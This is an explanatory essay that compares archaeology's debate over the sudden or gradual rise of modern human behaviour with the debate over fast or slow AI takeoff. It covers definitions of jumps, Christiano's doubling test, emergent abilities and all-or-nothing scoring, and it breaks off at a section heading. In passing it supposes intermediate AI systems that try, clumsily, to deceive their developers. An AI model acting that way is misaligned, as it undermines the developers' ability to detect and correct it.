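# Will transformative AI arrive as a threshold event or a long accumulation?

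## Two disputes about whether a change was sudden

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers who expect it disagree about how it will arrive. Some think AI will grow steadily more capable and useful, so that the world changes a good deal before anyone builds a system that can do everything a person can. Others think AI will have fairly limited effects until a developer builds a system far more capable than earlier ones, and that most of the change will follow at once.

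Archaeologists have had a similar argument about behavioural modernity, their name for a set of habits seen in people today: making art, wearing ornaments, trading over long distances and continually inventing new kinds of tool. They once took these habits to mark fully modern humans. Yet people with more or less modern skeletons lived in Africa long before the habits become common in the archaeological record. Either the habits came in a burst, long after the modern skeletons, or they built up slowly and left few traces at first. Decades of digging have changed the argument a great deal without settling it, and the mistakes archaeologists made along the way are useful to anyone who has to judge a claim of sudden change from patchy evidence.

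### When people began to behave like modern people

The archaeologist Richard Klein gave one of the clearest statements of the older account, the "human revolution", in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995). He argued that a group of new behaviours appeared abruptly between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. These included the first indisputable art and ornaments, the first routine shaping of bone, ivory and shell into standard tools, the first fishing, and the first movement of large quantities of good stone over scores or hundreds of kilometres. Klein accepted that earlier Africans flaked stone skilfully, made fire, hunted large mammals and at least sometimes buried their dead. But their tools hardly varied from place to place or from one millennium to the next, and he could not distinguish their behaviour from that of the Neanderthals.

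Klein thought a change in the brain caused the shift in behaviour, and his argument rests on timing. Until about 50,000 years ago, human bodies and behaviour changed together, both very slowly. After that, behaviour changed faster and faster while bodies stayed nearly the same. A neural change that gave people the modern ability to innovate would account for this break. It would also explain why people who had looked modern for about 50,000 years spread out of Africa only then, and why they replaced the Neanderthals when they did. By 2000, Klein was proposing "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation" as the trigger, according to extracts in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006).

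Klein acknowledged that his idea would be hard to test. The brain had reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, so any later change must have been in its internal organisation, and fossil skulls preserve almost no trace of that. He also had no good explanation for the Grotte du Renne, a site in central France where bone pendants lay alongside teeth that look Neanderthal. If Neanderthals could make ornaments, ornaments are poor evidence of a specifically modern brain. Later genetic research has not supported the idea either. Boeckx (2023) argues that stories in which one or a few genetic changes set off a recent cognitive revolution have lost their appeal, and *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that Klein had the order backwards, with genetic changes following cultural ones.

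Europe has the best record, and the changes in it do look like a revolution, but most of them coincide with the arrival of new people. Mellars (2002), in *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, lists a dozen changes between about 43,000 and 35,000 radiocarbon years ago, including bone flutes, carved figures, seashells carried several hundred kilometres inland and, in the better-studied regions, a sharp rise in the number of occupied sites. Any habits the newcomers brought will look sudden in Europe, however long they took to develop elsewhere, so the European record is poorly suited to showing how the behaviour arose.

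McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, looked instead at Africa's Middle Stone Age, which ran from about 300,000 to about 30,000 years ago. They argued that many parts of the supposed revolution, including bone tools, specialised hunting, long-distance trade, the use of pigment, and decoration, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before 50,000 years ago, scattered across sites far apart in space and time. They concluded that Africans had assembled the package gradually and that people later carried it to the rest of the Old World. They attributed the idea of a revolution to Eurocentric bias and a failure to appreciate how deep the African record goes.

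The charge of Eurocentrism is only partly fair to Klein. He too thought modern behaviour began in Africa, and he pointed to ostrich-eggshell beads from a Kenyan site, Enkapune ya Muto, that were older than anything comparable in Europe. Klein and his critics disagreed about when the change happened and how abrupt it was, because they disagreed about what to accept as evidence. Klein would credit early art or other modern markers only where excavators had found fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects in well-documented layers, because a lone early bead may have slipped down from a younger layer. That is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but the first examples of anything that spreads gradually will be few, and discarding them will make the start look later and more sudden than it was.

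Some of the early finds are still hard to dismiss. Klein himself named barbed bone points from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as perhaps the most serious obstacle to his account. They may be at least 90,000 years old, and if so, modern behaviour and modern bodies may have appeared together. Mellars adds pieces of red ochre with criss-cross engravings from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 75,000 to 80,000 years old, and perforated seashells from Qafzeh in Israel that precede the spread of similar ornaments in Europe by at least 50,000 years. He grants that new behaviour in Africa seems to have appeared gradually and unevenly, but insists that nobody can rule out short bursts of change within that long period. That seems right, given how few sites there are.

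Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found neither a sudden change nor a steady build-up across the continent. They agree with McBrearty and Brooks that there was no package and no threshold at which one became complete. Innovations appeared in one region and not in others, lasted for different lengths of time, and often led to nothing further. There were also long stretches in which very little changed. They think people had similar mental capacities throughout but expressed them unevenly, for several interacting reasons. Population size and connectedness were prominent among these.

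Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) describe the same pattern in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*. At one southern African site, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heat-treated their stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. After that, the site's record again resembles those of its neighbours. Cases like this are a problem for the gradual account because a list of first appearances can only get longer. A list for a whole continent will show accumulation even if every region lost what it had gained.

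Klein's idea of a single abrupt change has lost support. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage*, an excavation report on a site in Lesotho, describes the suite of "modern behaviours" in passing as largely discredited. But Meneganzin (2025), in *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, resists calls to drop the concept, arguing that there is still a transition to explain, whatever archaeologists call it.

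### What people mean by takeoff

The AI dispute is more recent, and its terms are less precise. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used "transformative AI" in 2016 to describe the kind of AI its grants were concerned with. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much too small, such as the "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

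That definition sets a magnitude but gives no test for whether a change has reached it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that, even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what it would mean for this to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition is also about effects, so a system that could remake society but has never left the laboratory is not yet transformative. The ability and the transformation can therefore have different dates, and people who argue about "when it arrives" do not always mean the same one.

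Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts uses the word more loosely, to mean AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale from *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

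The usual reason for expecting a takeoff is that AI can help build better AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* starts from a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI system, then imagines successors that do 2%, 5% or 50%, and finally one that could do all of it. Suppose the AI's share of the work takes almost no time and the human share takes as long as before. If the AI does a fraction *s* of the work, research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is about 1% faster when *s* is 1%, twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Real research would be messier, but even in this crude model, a share that rises smoothly produces a speed that seems to explode near the end.

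On the continuous view, AI passes through all the intermediate stages, and each has large effects. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a person can). He suggests testing this view by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

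On the discontinuous view, whose best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI lacks something important until a developer supplies it, and systems without it affect the world comparatively little. The economy might therefore look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI transforms the world, without first doubling in size over four years.

The labels are misleading. Christiano calls his own expectation "slow takeoff", but an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. The two camps also largely agree that change will be quick once AI is well past human level. Christiano thinks they disagree mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists.

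### What hangs on the answer

If progress is continuous, people will live for a while with AI systems that can do real damage but not the worst damage. Governments will get some warning, and engineers can try a safety method, watch it fail and fix it while the damage from failure is still limited. If progress is discontinuous, the first system that really needs the method may also be the first on which anyone can test it, and a mistake at that point could be hard to reverse.

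Whether progress comes in jumps also matters for competition. The first developer to make a jump has, for a time, a system that no rival can come close to matching, and it could use that time to pull far ahead or impose terms on everyone else. Under continuous progress, a rival a few months behind has a system that is only somewhat worse. But continuous progress is less reassuring if it is fast enough. A lead of a few months may then be worth as much as a jump, and a warning two years ahead is of little use to a legislature that needs three years to act.

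### How far the comparison goes

Nobody can directly observe Klein's "capacity for Culture" or the general ability of an AI system, so people on every side of both disputes argue from proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for them. Archaeologists use beads, bone points and engraved ochre. AI researchers use test scores, the length of the tasks a system can finish or, like Christiano, the growth of the world economy. The record of these proxies is incomplete, because bone rots and companies publish only some of what they know.

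This inference can go wrong in two ways. The surviving record may misrepresent what people did, and people may have been capable of more than they did. Sterelny and Hiscock think the gap between behaviour and ability widened during prehistory because, as people relied more on teaching, cooperation and inherited know-how, less could be inferred from their tools about any individual's abilities. Similarly, the same AI model can accomplish more with better tools or more time. Inferring a leap in a system's underlying ability from a leap in what it achieves therefore needs the same kind of support as Klein's inference from changes in behaviour to changes in the brain.

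AI researchers have a large advantage over archaeologists because the people who made what they study are alive and keep records. Developers hold training logs, internal test results and unreleased models, and anyone who still has an old model can run a new test on it. Nobody can ask the people of Blombos Cave what their engravings were for. But the AI record is very short. The Middle Stone Age lasted about 270,000 years, while the measurements behind claims about AI takeoff cover only a few years, so a single unusual year can change the whole trend. The AI question is also about the future, and a smooth trend up to now does not rule out a jump next year. Archaeologists can wait another twenty years for better sites, but conclusive evidence about AI may come too late to be useful.

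Judging a claimed jump starts with deciding what would count as one, then choosing a measure, allowing for gaps in the record and testing whether the trend really breaks. Past jumps can show how much to expect one beforehand, and looking for a mechanism can show whether a gradual cause could have produced a sudden change. Anthropic's progress in 2025 and 2026 is recent and documented well enough to examine using all of these steps. The practical problem is then how to write and apply safety rules that take effect at a threshold when the underlying quantity may change gradually.

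## Decide what would count as a threshold

Two people can agree on a forecast of AI progress and still disagree about whether it is sudden, because people use the word for several kinds of change. Nobody can check a claim that AI will arrive suddenly until the person making it says which quantity will change and how.

### Four meanings of "sudden"

Suppose AI systems' scores on a benchmark have risen by 2 points a year for a long time. People might call any of four later changes sudden, and each needs its own test.

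| Meaning | What would happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Step in level | One new system scores 30 points more than the last, and scores then go back to rising 2 points a year | Work out how many years the gain would have taken at the old rate |
| Change in rate | Scores begin to rise 6 points a year and keep doing so | Compare the rate over several measurements before and after, and check that the faster rate lasts |
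| Tipping point | Developers add computing power steadily, and beyond a certain amount the scores respond very differently | Plot scores against computing power instead of the date, and look for the amount at which the relation changes |
| Jump in effects | Scores rise as before, but employment or economic output changes abruptly | Measure employment or output directly |

Any of these can happen without the others. A developer might make a huge advance and keep it in the laboratory, or a price cut might give millions of people access to an old ability. They can also occur together, as in Klein's account of the human revolution, which included both a step in the brain and a change in the rate at which behaviour developed.

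Claims about tipping points are often the vaguest. Someone who says that everything will be different "once we have AGI" is usually predicting a tipping point without saying what would cause it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, advises people who expect such a change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to very rapid self-improvement, while AI as adaptable as a person might lead to massive job losses. Either prediction could come true without the other.

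Toner thinks AGI no longer works as a milestone. The differences between definitions hardly mattered when AI was far from meeting any of them, but current systems meet some and fall well short of others. Serious people have variously said that AGI arrived in April 2025, December 2025 or February 2026, while others think it is at least a decade away.

### How to size a step

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the most exact definition of a step. It measures a jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the time since the previous measurement. In its example, a measure that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 over five years, which is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large".

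Because this definition subtracts expected progress, a field has not jumped if it stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in a day. The people who lived through that day would surely have called it sudden, though.

Measuring jumps in years allows comparisons between ships and chess programs, but it requires a much larger improvement in fields that move quickly. A measure that grows by 2% a year needs to rise by only about 22% to make a ten-year jump, while one that doubles every year needs to rise about a thousandfold. So an advance in AI could alarm everyone who works on it and still fall well short of a ten-year jump.

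The answer also depends on the old trend, which AI Impacts' researchers identify using their own judgement. They treat most trends as either straight lines or steady percentage growth, and they choose when each trend starts. After one jump they keep the old trend as their best guess, but after two in a row they accept the faster pace as a new trend. They call a jump "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure a real surprise. That seems the right precaution, because a point far from a line through three scattered measurements is not very surprising.

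A measure's rise from zero to a positive number is a common kind of jump, but it should not count as a threshold. There is no earlier rate to compare it with, so the jump is in effect infinitely large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first Xootr scooter, which took the number of Xootr scooters in the world from none to one. The first AGI will also take the number of AGIs from none to one, even if progress towards it was perfectly smooth. AI Impacts argues that an important new technology should also affect some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. A jump in that broader measure would be much more interesting.

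A test for steps can also miss a change in rate. Suppose the score that had been rising by 2 points a year starts to rise by 6. Each year then brings three years' worth of progress at the old rate. That is a jump of only two years beyond the old trend, so no single year comes close to the ten-year mark. After a decade, though, the score is 40 points above the old trend, or 20 years ahead of it.

### Christiano's test

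Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Applying the test doesn't require deciding which system counts as AGI. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In a "slow" takeoff where world output doubled in eight years, then four, then two, then one, growth would rise from about 9% a year to 100%, and output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 94 years.

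The test measures AI's effects, which may lag behind its abilities. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this objection by dividing the economy into the part that AI drives and the rest. While the AI part is small, it can grow very quickly without changing the total much. AI could therefore improve gradually for years and noticeably affect world output only when it was about to transform the world.

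A reply to that objection, apparently by Christiano, uses a simple example. Suppose AI can do any work a person can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 while AI output goes from 1/27 to 1/9, 1/3, 1 and then 3, the total goes from 1.04 to 1.11, 1.33, 2 and then 4. Output first doubles within a year in the last step, from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, it grows from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. So this barely counts as a slow takeoff, and annual growth was only 7% three years before it reached 100%.

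If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases. Christiano's test therefore separates faster takeoffs from slower ones, but it cannot show whether AI progress was continuous.

The reply put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from an earlier estimate of 30%, but almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary. It put the chance of a much more abrupt takeoff below 10%. People and AI systems will probably also produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would raise output earlier and make the takeoff slower.

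### Steep slopes and true steps

*Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step, where a quantity jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Only a slope has intermediate systems, such as one that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly.

A commenter on that essay asked whether this makes any practical difference if AI goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The author thought it did, since developers who were watching closely could stop the training halfway. The commenter replied that even a year or two would be too short to solve the safety problems, and that competition would prevent anyone from pausing. By then they were discussing the same curve but disagreed about whether people would make any use of the time available. Calling the curve "continuous" or "discontinuous"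 could not settle that.

Another commenter suggested that a continuous change is effectively a step once it happens faster than people can observe it and respond. This is probably the most useful definition of a threshold, although the threshold then depends on how quickly the people affected can respond. A change that takes six months is gradual for an engineer who can stop a training run in an afternoon, but sudden for a school system that revises its curriculum every five years.

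Part of the takeoff dispute is about the course of AI progress rather than the definition of a threshold. Christiano and Yudkowsky would draw different curves for the years before AGI even if they used the same terms.

Whether a line looks steep also depends on how much time the chart covers. The burst of new behaviour that Klein described took up to 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have been writing. On a 30-centimetre-wide chart of the past 300,000 years, it takes up at most one centimetre. Someone who studies the whole of human evolution can reasonably call that an instant, but the roughly 400 generations who lived through it may never have noticed anything change.

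Steady percentage growth causes a similar confusion. If a quantity doubles every year for 20 years, halfway through it has reached only about a thousandth of its final value. On an ordinary chart it appears to do nothing for most of the period and then explode. A chart of just the first ten years has the same shape, with the explosion ten years earlier. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, both charts show straight lines. Percentage growth has sped up only if the doubling time has shortened. It shortens in Christiano's sequence of eight, four, two and one years, so that curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

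The time between measurements also affects whether progress looks like a jump. When measured annually, the score that sped up from 2 points a year to 6 never jumped by more than two years. If it is measured only every ten years, it gains 60 points between measurements. That is 30 years of progress at the old rate in ten years, a 20-year jump that AI Impacts would class as substantial. This problem is especially likely to matter in archaeology, where thousands of years may separate one layer from the next. AI Impacts tries to avoid it by not counting a point as a jump when it thinks earlier data are missing.

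Time may not be the best measure to plot progress against. *Continuity Assumptions* mentions AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that learned to play the board game Go far better than earlier ones. Their jump in ability is much less pronounced when plotted against the effort spent on learning. If a developer spends that effort much faster than anyone did before, ability can jump suddenly over time even though it rises gradually with effort.

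### Capability and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of AI capability will have sudden effects. They expect AGI to have neither the unmistakable arrival nor the immediate consequences of the atomic bomb. Before a new ability does much for the economy, companies have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable mainly for how long it lasted.

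Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, or how well it can solve a given task, from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", combines the two. However capable an AI system is, it cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients. A laboratory test of the system alone could not show whether it met OpenAI's definition.

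This is a claim about effects, and it is compatible with a large step in capability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) tells readers not to find the view more convincing because a new model is disappointing, or less convincing because of a breakthrough. Benchmark results can therefore do little to confirm or refute the claim. The evidence has to come from what people and organisations do with AI.

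One reply compares AI to early cars, which were poor and for a long time made little difference to horse owners. That changed once cars became better than horses, which took no sudden improvement, and the slow spread of the bad cars gave little idea of what would follow. AI might similarly have small effects until it can replace a worker completely. A gradualist can answer that cars still replaced horses slowly, and that many bad cars came before the usable ones.

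In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) examined how tractors replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Economists often take such a long delay as a sign of obstacles to adoption, but Manuelli and Seshadri found that a simple growth model without such obstacles could account for it. Tractors kept improving throughout the period and, more importantly, horses needed a lot of labour and became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. If delays like this are mostly a matter of cost and quality, AI could spread much faster than tractors did, because it is improving much faster. But the changeover still took about fifty years, so this is a poor precedent for sudden replacement. Farms also differ, so there is no reason to expect them all to reach the point of switching in the same year.

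The more serious reply is that AI companies can use AI themselves. In Cotra and Narayanan (2025), *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, worries that these companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that most of the effects on everyone else would come late and close together. Cotra thinks Narayanan is asking when AI will have replaced every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as medicine and law. She is asking where the first explosive consequences will appear, which depends on the fastest adopters. An AI company can adopt AI about as fast as anyone could, because the engineers who build the system also use it and decide how to reorganise their work around it.

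There is now some evidence that this has begun. In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. This suggests that one company changed how it works within a few years, though it does not mean that AI progress also increased eightfold. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) argues that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress without most of the public or policymakers really noticing, especially early on.

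Narayanan replied to Cotra that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies, partly because AI has to learn much of what it needs from being used in real organisations. He said his view would change substantially if a look inside the companies showed that people trusted AI systems to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant amounts of money. Anthropic's figure for code is far short of that. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow in *AGI is not a milestone* that unlimited self-improvement, if possible, might produce some discontinuities in AI's effects, and they admit in a later guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Their confidence in gradual effects therefore depends a good deal on whether AI becomes capable of improving itself.

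AI use has spread quickly outside AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Among organisations, adoption reached 88%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies, at least for first use. However, chatbots have an easier start because most people already own a device that can run them.

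Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count people who have access to AI or have tried it, when what matters is how much they use it and what for. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. Both findings are good reasons not to read too much into the 53%, although they are older than the Stanford figures.

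Use of thinking models was low, but it rose dramatically with GPT-5, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capability matters little until someone builds a good product around it. It also shows that effects can jump with hardly any change in capability, because an obstacle to adoption can disappear for very many people at once.

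Employment is a harder test than adoption, because employers usually have to reorganise work before they need fewer people. A clinic that uses AI only to type up dictated notes may count as an adopter and still employ as many people as before. But stable employment would not settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because they think people will move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and Cotra would expect it too as long as AI companies reserved their best systems for research. A sharp fall in employment across many unrelated occupations within a year or two would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, unless something else, such as a recession, explained it.

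## Choose what to measure

After defining the kind of change they expect, people still have to choose what to measure. That choice can decide the answer, because some proxies make a gradual change look like a jump and others hide a real jump. Archaeologists ran into this problem with trait lists. To decide whether a group of people was behaviourally modern, they compared what the group left behind with a list of things modern people do.

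### Modern or not

The archaeologist John Shea explains where the lists came from in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011). European sites from the time of the human revolution contain the kinds of things Klein listed, such as art, bone tools and signs of fishing. They also contain regularly shaped stone blades, projectile weapons and signs of burial rites, food storage and specialised hunting. Older European sites have a narrow range of simple tools, and the human bones in them come from Neanderthals and other early humans. The new items therefore seemed to mark the arrival of fully modern people.

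In the 1920s and 1930s, European-trained archaeologists such as Dorothy Garrod and Louis Leakey began digging in the Near East and Africa, expecting to find the same sequence. Instead, they found *Homo sapiens* skeletons alongside tools of the older European types. Archaeologists assumed that these people had lived just before the revolution, but some had lived much earlier. The Ethiopian fossils that Shea mentions are 165,000 to 195,000 years old.

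Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean objected in 2003 that archaeologists had taken the lists from the European record and had no theory of how each trait reflected the mind. A list taken from Europe partly measures whether people lived as Europeans did during the last ice age. People who could gather food all year had little reason to store it, however clever they were. Without a theory, nobody can say why fishing should require a better mind, since people might have started fishing simply because game was scarce. Shea makes a similar complaint about projectile weapons in *Behavioral Modernity vs. Complexity*, a talk summary from CARTA, a centre for research on human origins. He thinks archaeologists linked these weapons to modern behaviour only after finding early examples they needed to explain.

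The lists also produced a yes-or-no verdict, which has to change on a single date even if the traits built up slowly. Suppose people in some region adopt one new trait every 10,000 years, and archaeologists require eight traits out of ten. The region counts as "not modern" for 80,000 years and then as "modern" once the eighth trait appears, although that trait was no bigger a change than the seventh.

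Present-day people can fail the test too. When they need a cutting edge quickly, some knock flakes off a river pebble, and Shea points out that the result can be indistinguishable from the work of *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest human species. The simplest tools at a site show what people needed that day, so they are a poor guide to the best tools those people could make.

Shea proposed that archaeologists measure variability instead. He took an old classification of stone-working into five broad methods, from striking flakes off a pebble to making tiny blades for arrows and sickles. He then noted which methods people had used at East African sites dating from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago. People had used a wide range of methods throughout, and particular methods came and went, so he found neither a revolution nor a steady accumulation. In a longer paper on the same evidence, *Homo sapiens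 is as homo sapiens was* (2011), he concluded that the concept of behavioural modernity was no longer useful for research on human origins.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. Shea himself calls the classification a crude instrument. A site where people used all five methods cannot score any higher, whatever else they invented. More than 30,000 years ago, people in Australia began to grind and polish the edges of their tools. The tools cut better and were easier to resharpen, but none of the five methods covers grinding or polishing. Shea's study is good evidence against a sudden change in basic stone-working in East Africa, but it would have missed a change in almost anything else.

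### Counting the steps

A graded measure can register smaller differences. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps people needed to make a stone tool. In an interview for Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, Paige compared these to the steps of a recipe. The sample was 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

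Paige and Perreault wanted to know when people began to depend on cumulative culture, meaning know-how that builds up over generations until no one person could invent it all. To find out how complicated a tool could be without it, they counted the steps in tools made by apes, by people with no experience of working stone, and by experimenters who struck flakes at random. These tools took between one and six steps to make.

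The oldest stone tools, from 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago, took two to four steps to make. For more than a million years after that, tools took four to seven. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (Arizona State University, 2024) reports that the number rose quickly after about 600,000 years ago, to between 5 and 18. This was the first time tools became significantly more complex than anyone would expect without cumulative culture.

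This is more than ten times as long ago as Klein's revolution, and long before the Middle Stone Age. Klein was asking about a different set of behaviours, so it does not refute him. But two archaeologists could agree about every find and still date "when human technology took off" more than half a million years apart.

Even with a graded measure, the date when people crossed a line can shift greatly depending on how researchers define the line. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) concluded that tools had passed the baseline by about 1.8 million years ago, when people at one site used a seven-step method. The most complicated ape tool in the comparison, a brush-tipped stick that chimpanzees use to fish for termites, took six steps. Paige and Perreault (2024) asked when tools had become *significantly* more complex than the baseline, and arrived at a date 1.2 million years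 later.

The result of the earlier analysis also depended heavily on what Paige counted. He looked for a change in the rate of progress using the number of steps and, separately, the number of different tool types and techniques at each site. The step counts suggested that progress sped up at some time between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. The counts of types and techniques were compatible with a change at almost any date, or with a steady rate throughout. The result from the step counts became nearly as uncertain once he allowed for there being many more recent sites than older ones.

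Step counts also bear out Sterelny and Hiscock's warning that tools can reflect teaching as much as individual ability. The longest sequences in Paige's sample come from the last 12,000 years, when some societies could support craft specialists and apprentices. In Hawaii, for example, a privileged class of specialists made stone adzes that few modern toolmakers have the skill to copy.

### Abilities that seem to appear all at once

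AI researchers have also argued about whether a jump came from the measure. Their argument concerned language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In a typical test, researchers gave models a few worked examples and then a new problem. Models up to a certain size did no better than chance, and larger ones did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding as emergent abilities.

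If abilities really do appear like this, tests on a small model give little warning of what a large one will be able to do. That would make it much harder to tell in advance whether the next model will be dangerous.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Researchers had often used all-or-nothing scores, which gave a model no credit unless its whole answer was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same models with measures that registered partial improvement, such as the probability a model gave to each correct piece of the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

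Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right. If mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
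| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Improving from 0.50 to 0.80 on each step raises the all-or-nothing score by only 11 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it by about 80. Someone who saw only the all-or-nothing score would think the model had learned almost nothing for a long time and then learned nearly everything at once.

With longer tasks, the success rate rises later and more steeply. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and it needs 99.9% accuracy per step to reach 90%. The rise is still continuous, since a model with intermediate accuracy would get an intermediate score. But if a developer releases one model with 80% accuracy per step and the next with 99%, the public will see AI go from usually failing a ten-step task to usually completing it.

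The score for each step can mislead people in the opposite direction. A model that improves from 0.95 to 0.99 makes a fifth as many mistakes, but on a chart the four-point gain may look as though progress is running out.

The all-or-nothing score is still useful even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, because for many purposes only finished work has any value. A program that won't run because of one wrong line is no use, and neither is a payment that goes to the wrong account after nine correct steps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that unsupervised work requires near-perfect reliability, far above the 50% success rate that some well-known AI measurements use. For an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised, the jump in the score is real, because the system has gone from useless to useful. But the jump does not show that anything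 sudden happened inside the model, and an employer who also tracked the score for each step would have had some warning.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers use graded measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes experiments in which Gu and colleagues trained models on a mix of made-up biographies and web text. How well the models learned the biographical facts changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mix. The changes also appeared in a continuous score of how well the models predicted text they had not seen in training.

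*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous properties of the models' text, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time during training. These shifts are hard to attribute to a pass mark, because the study didn't use one. However, they occurred within the training of a single model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

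The survey also describes training runs that differ only in their random starting point but fall into two distinct groups, even under smoother measures. Averages can hide this split. If each run either acquires an ability or doesn't, and the share that acquire it grows gradually with size, the average will rise smoothly even though no single run does.

So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. The remaining cases come from small models or controlled experiments on narrow skills, so they are weak evidence about whether general ability will jump. The survey also includes a more radical argument, that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers have to find a mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. That is a sensible requirement for a claim about how the model works, but a good curve is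 enough for someone who only wants to know what the next model will be able to do.

### Thousands of tasks from real jobs

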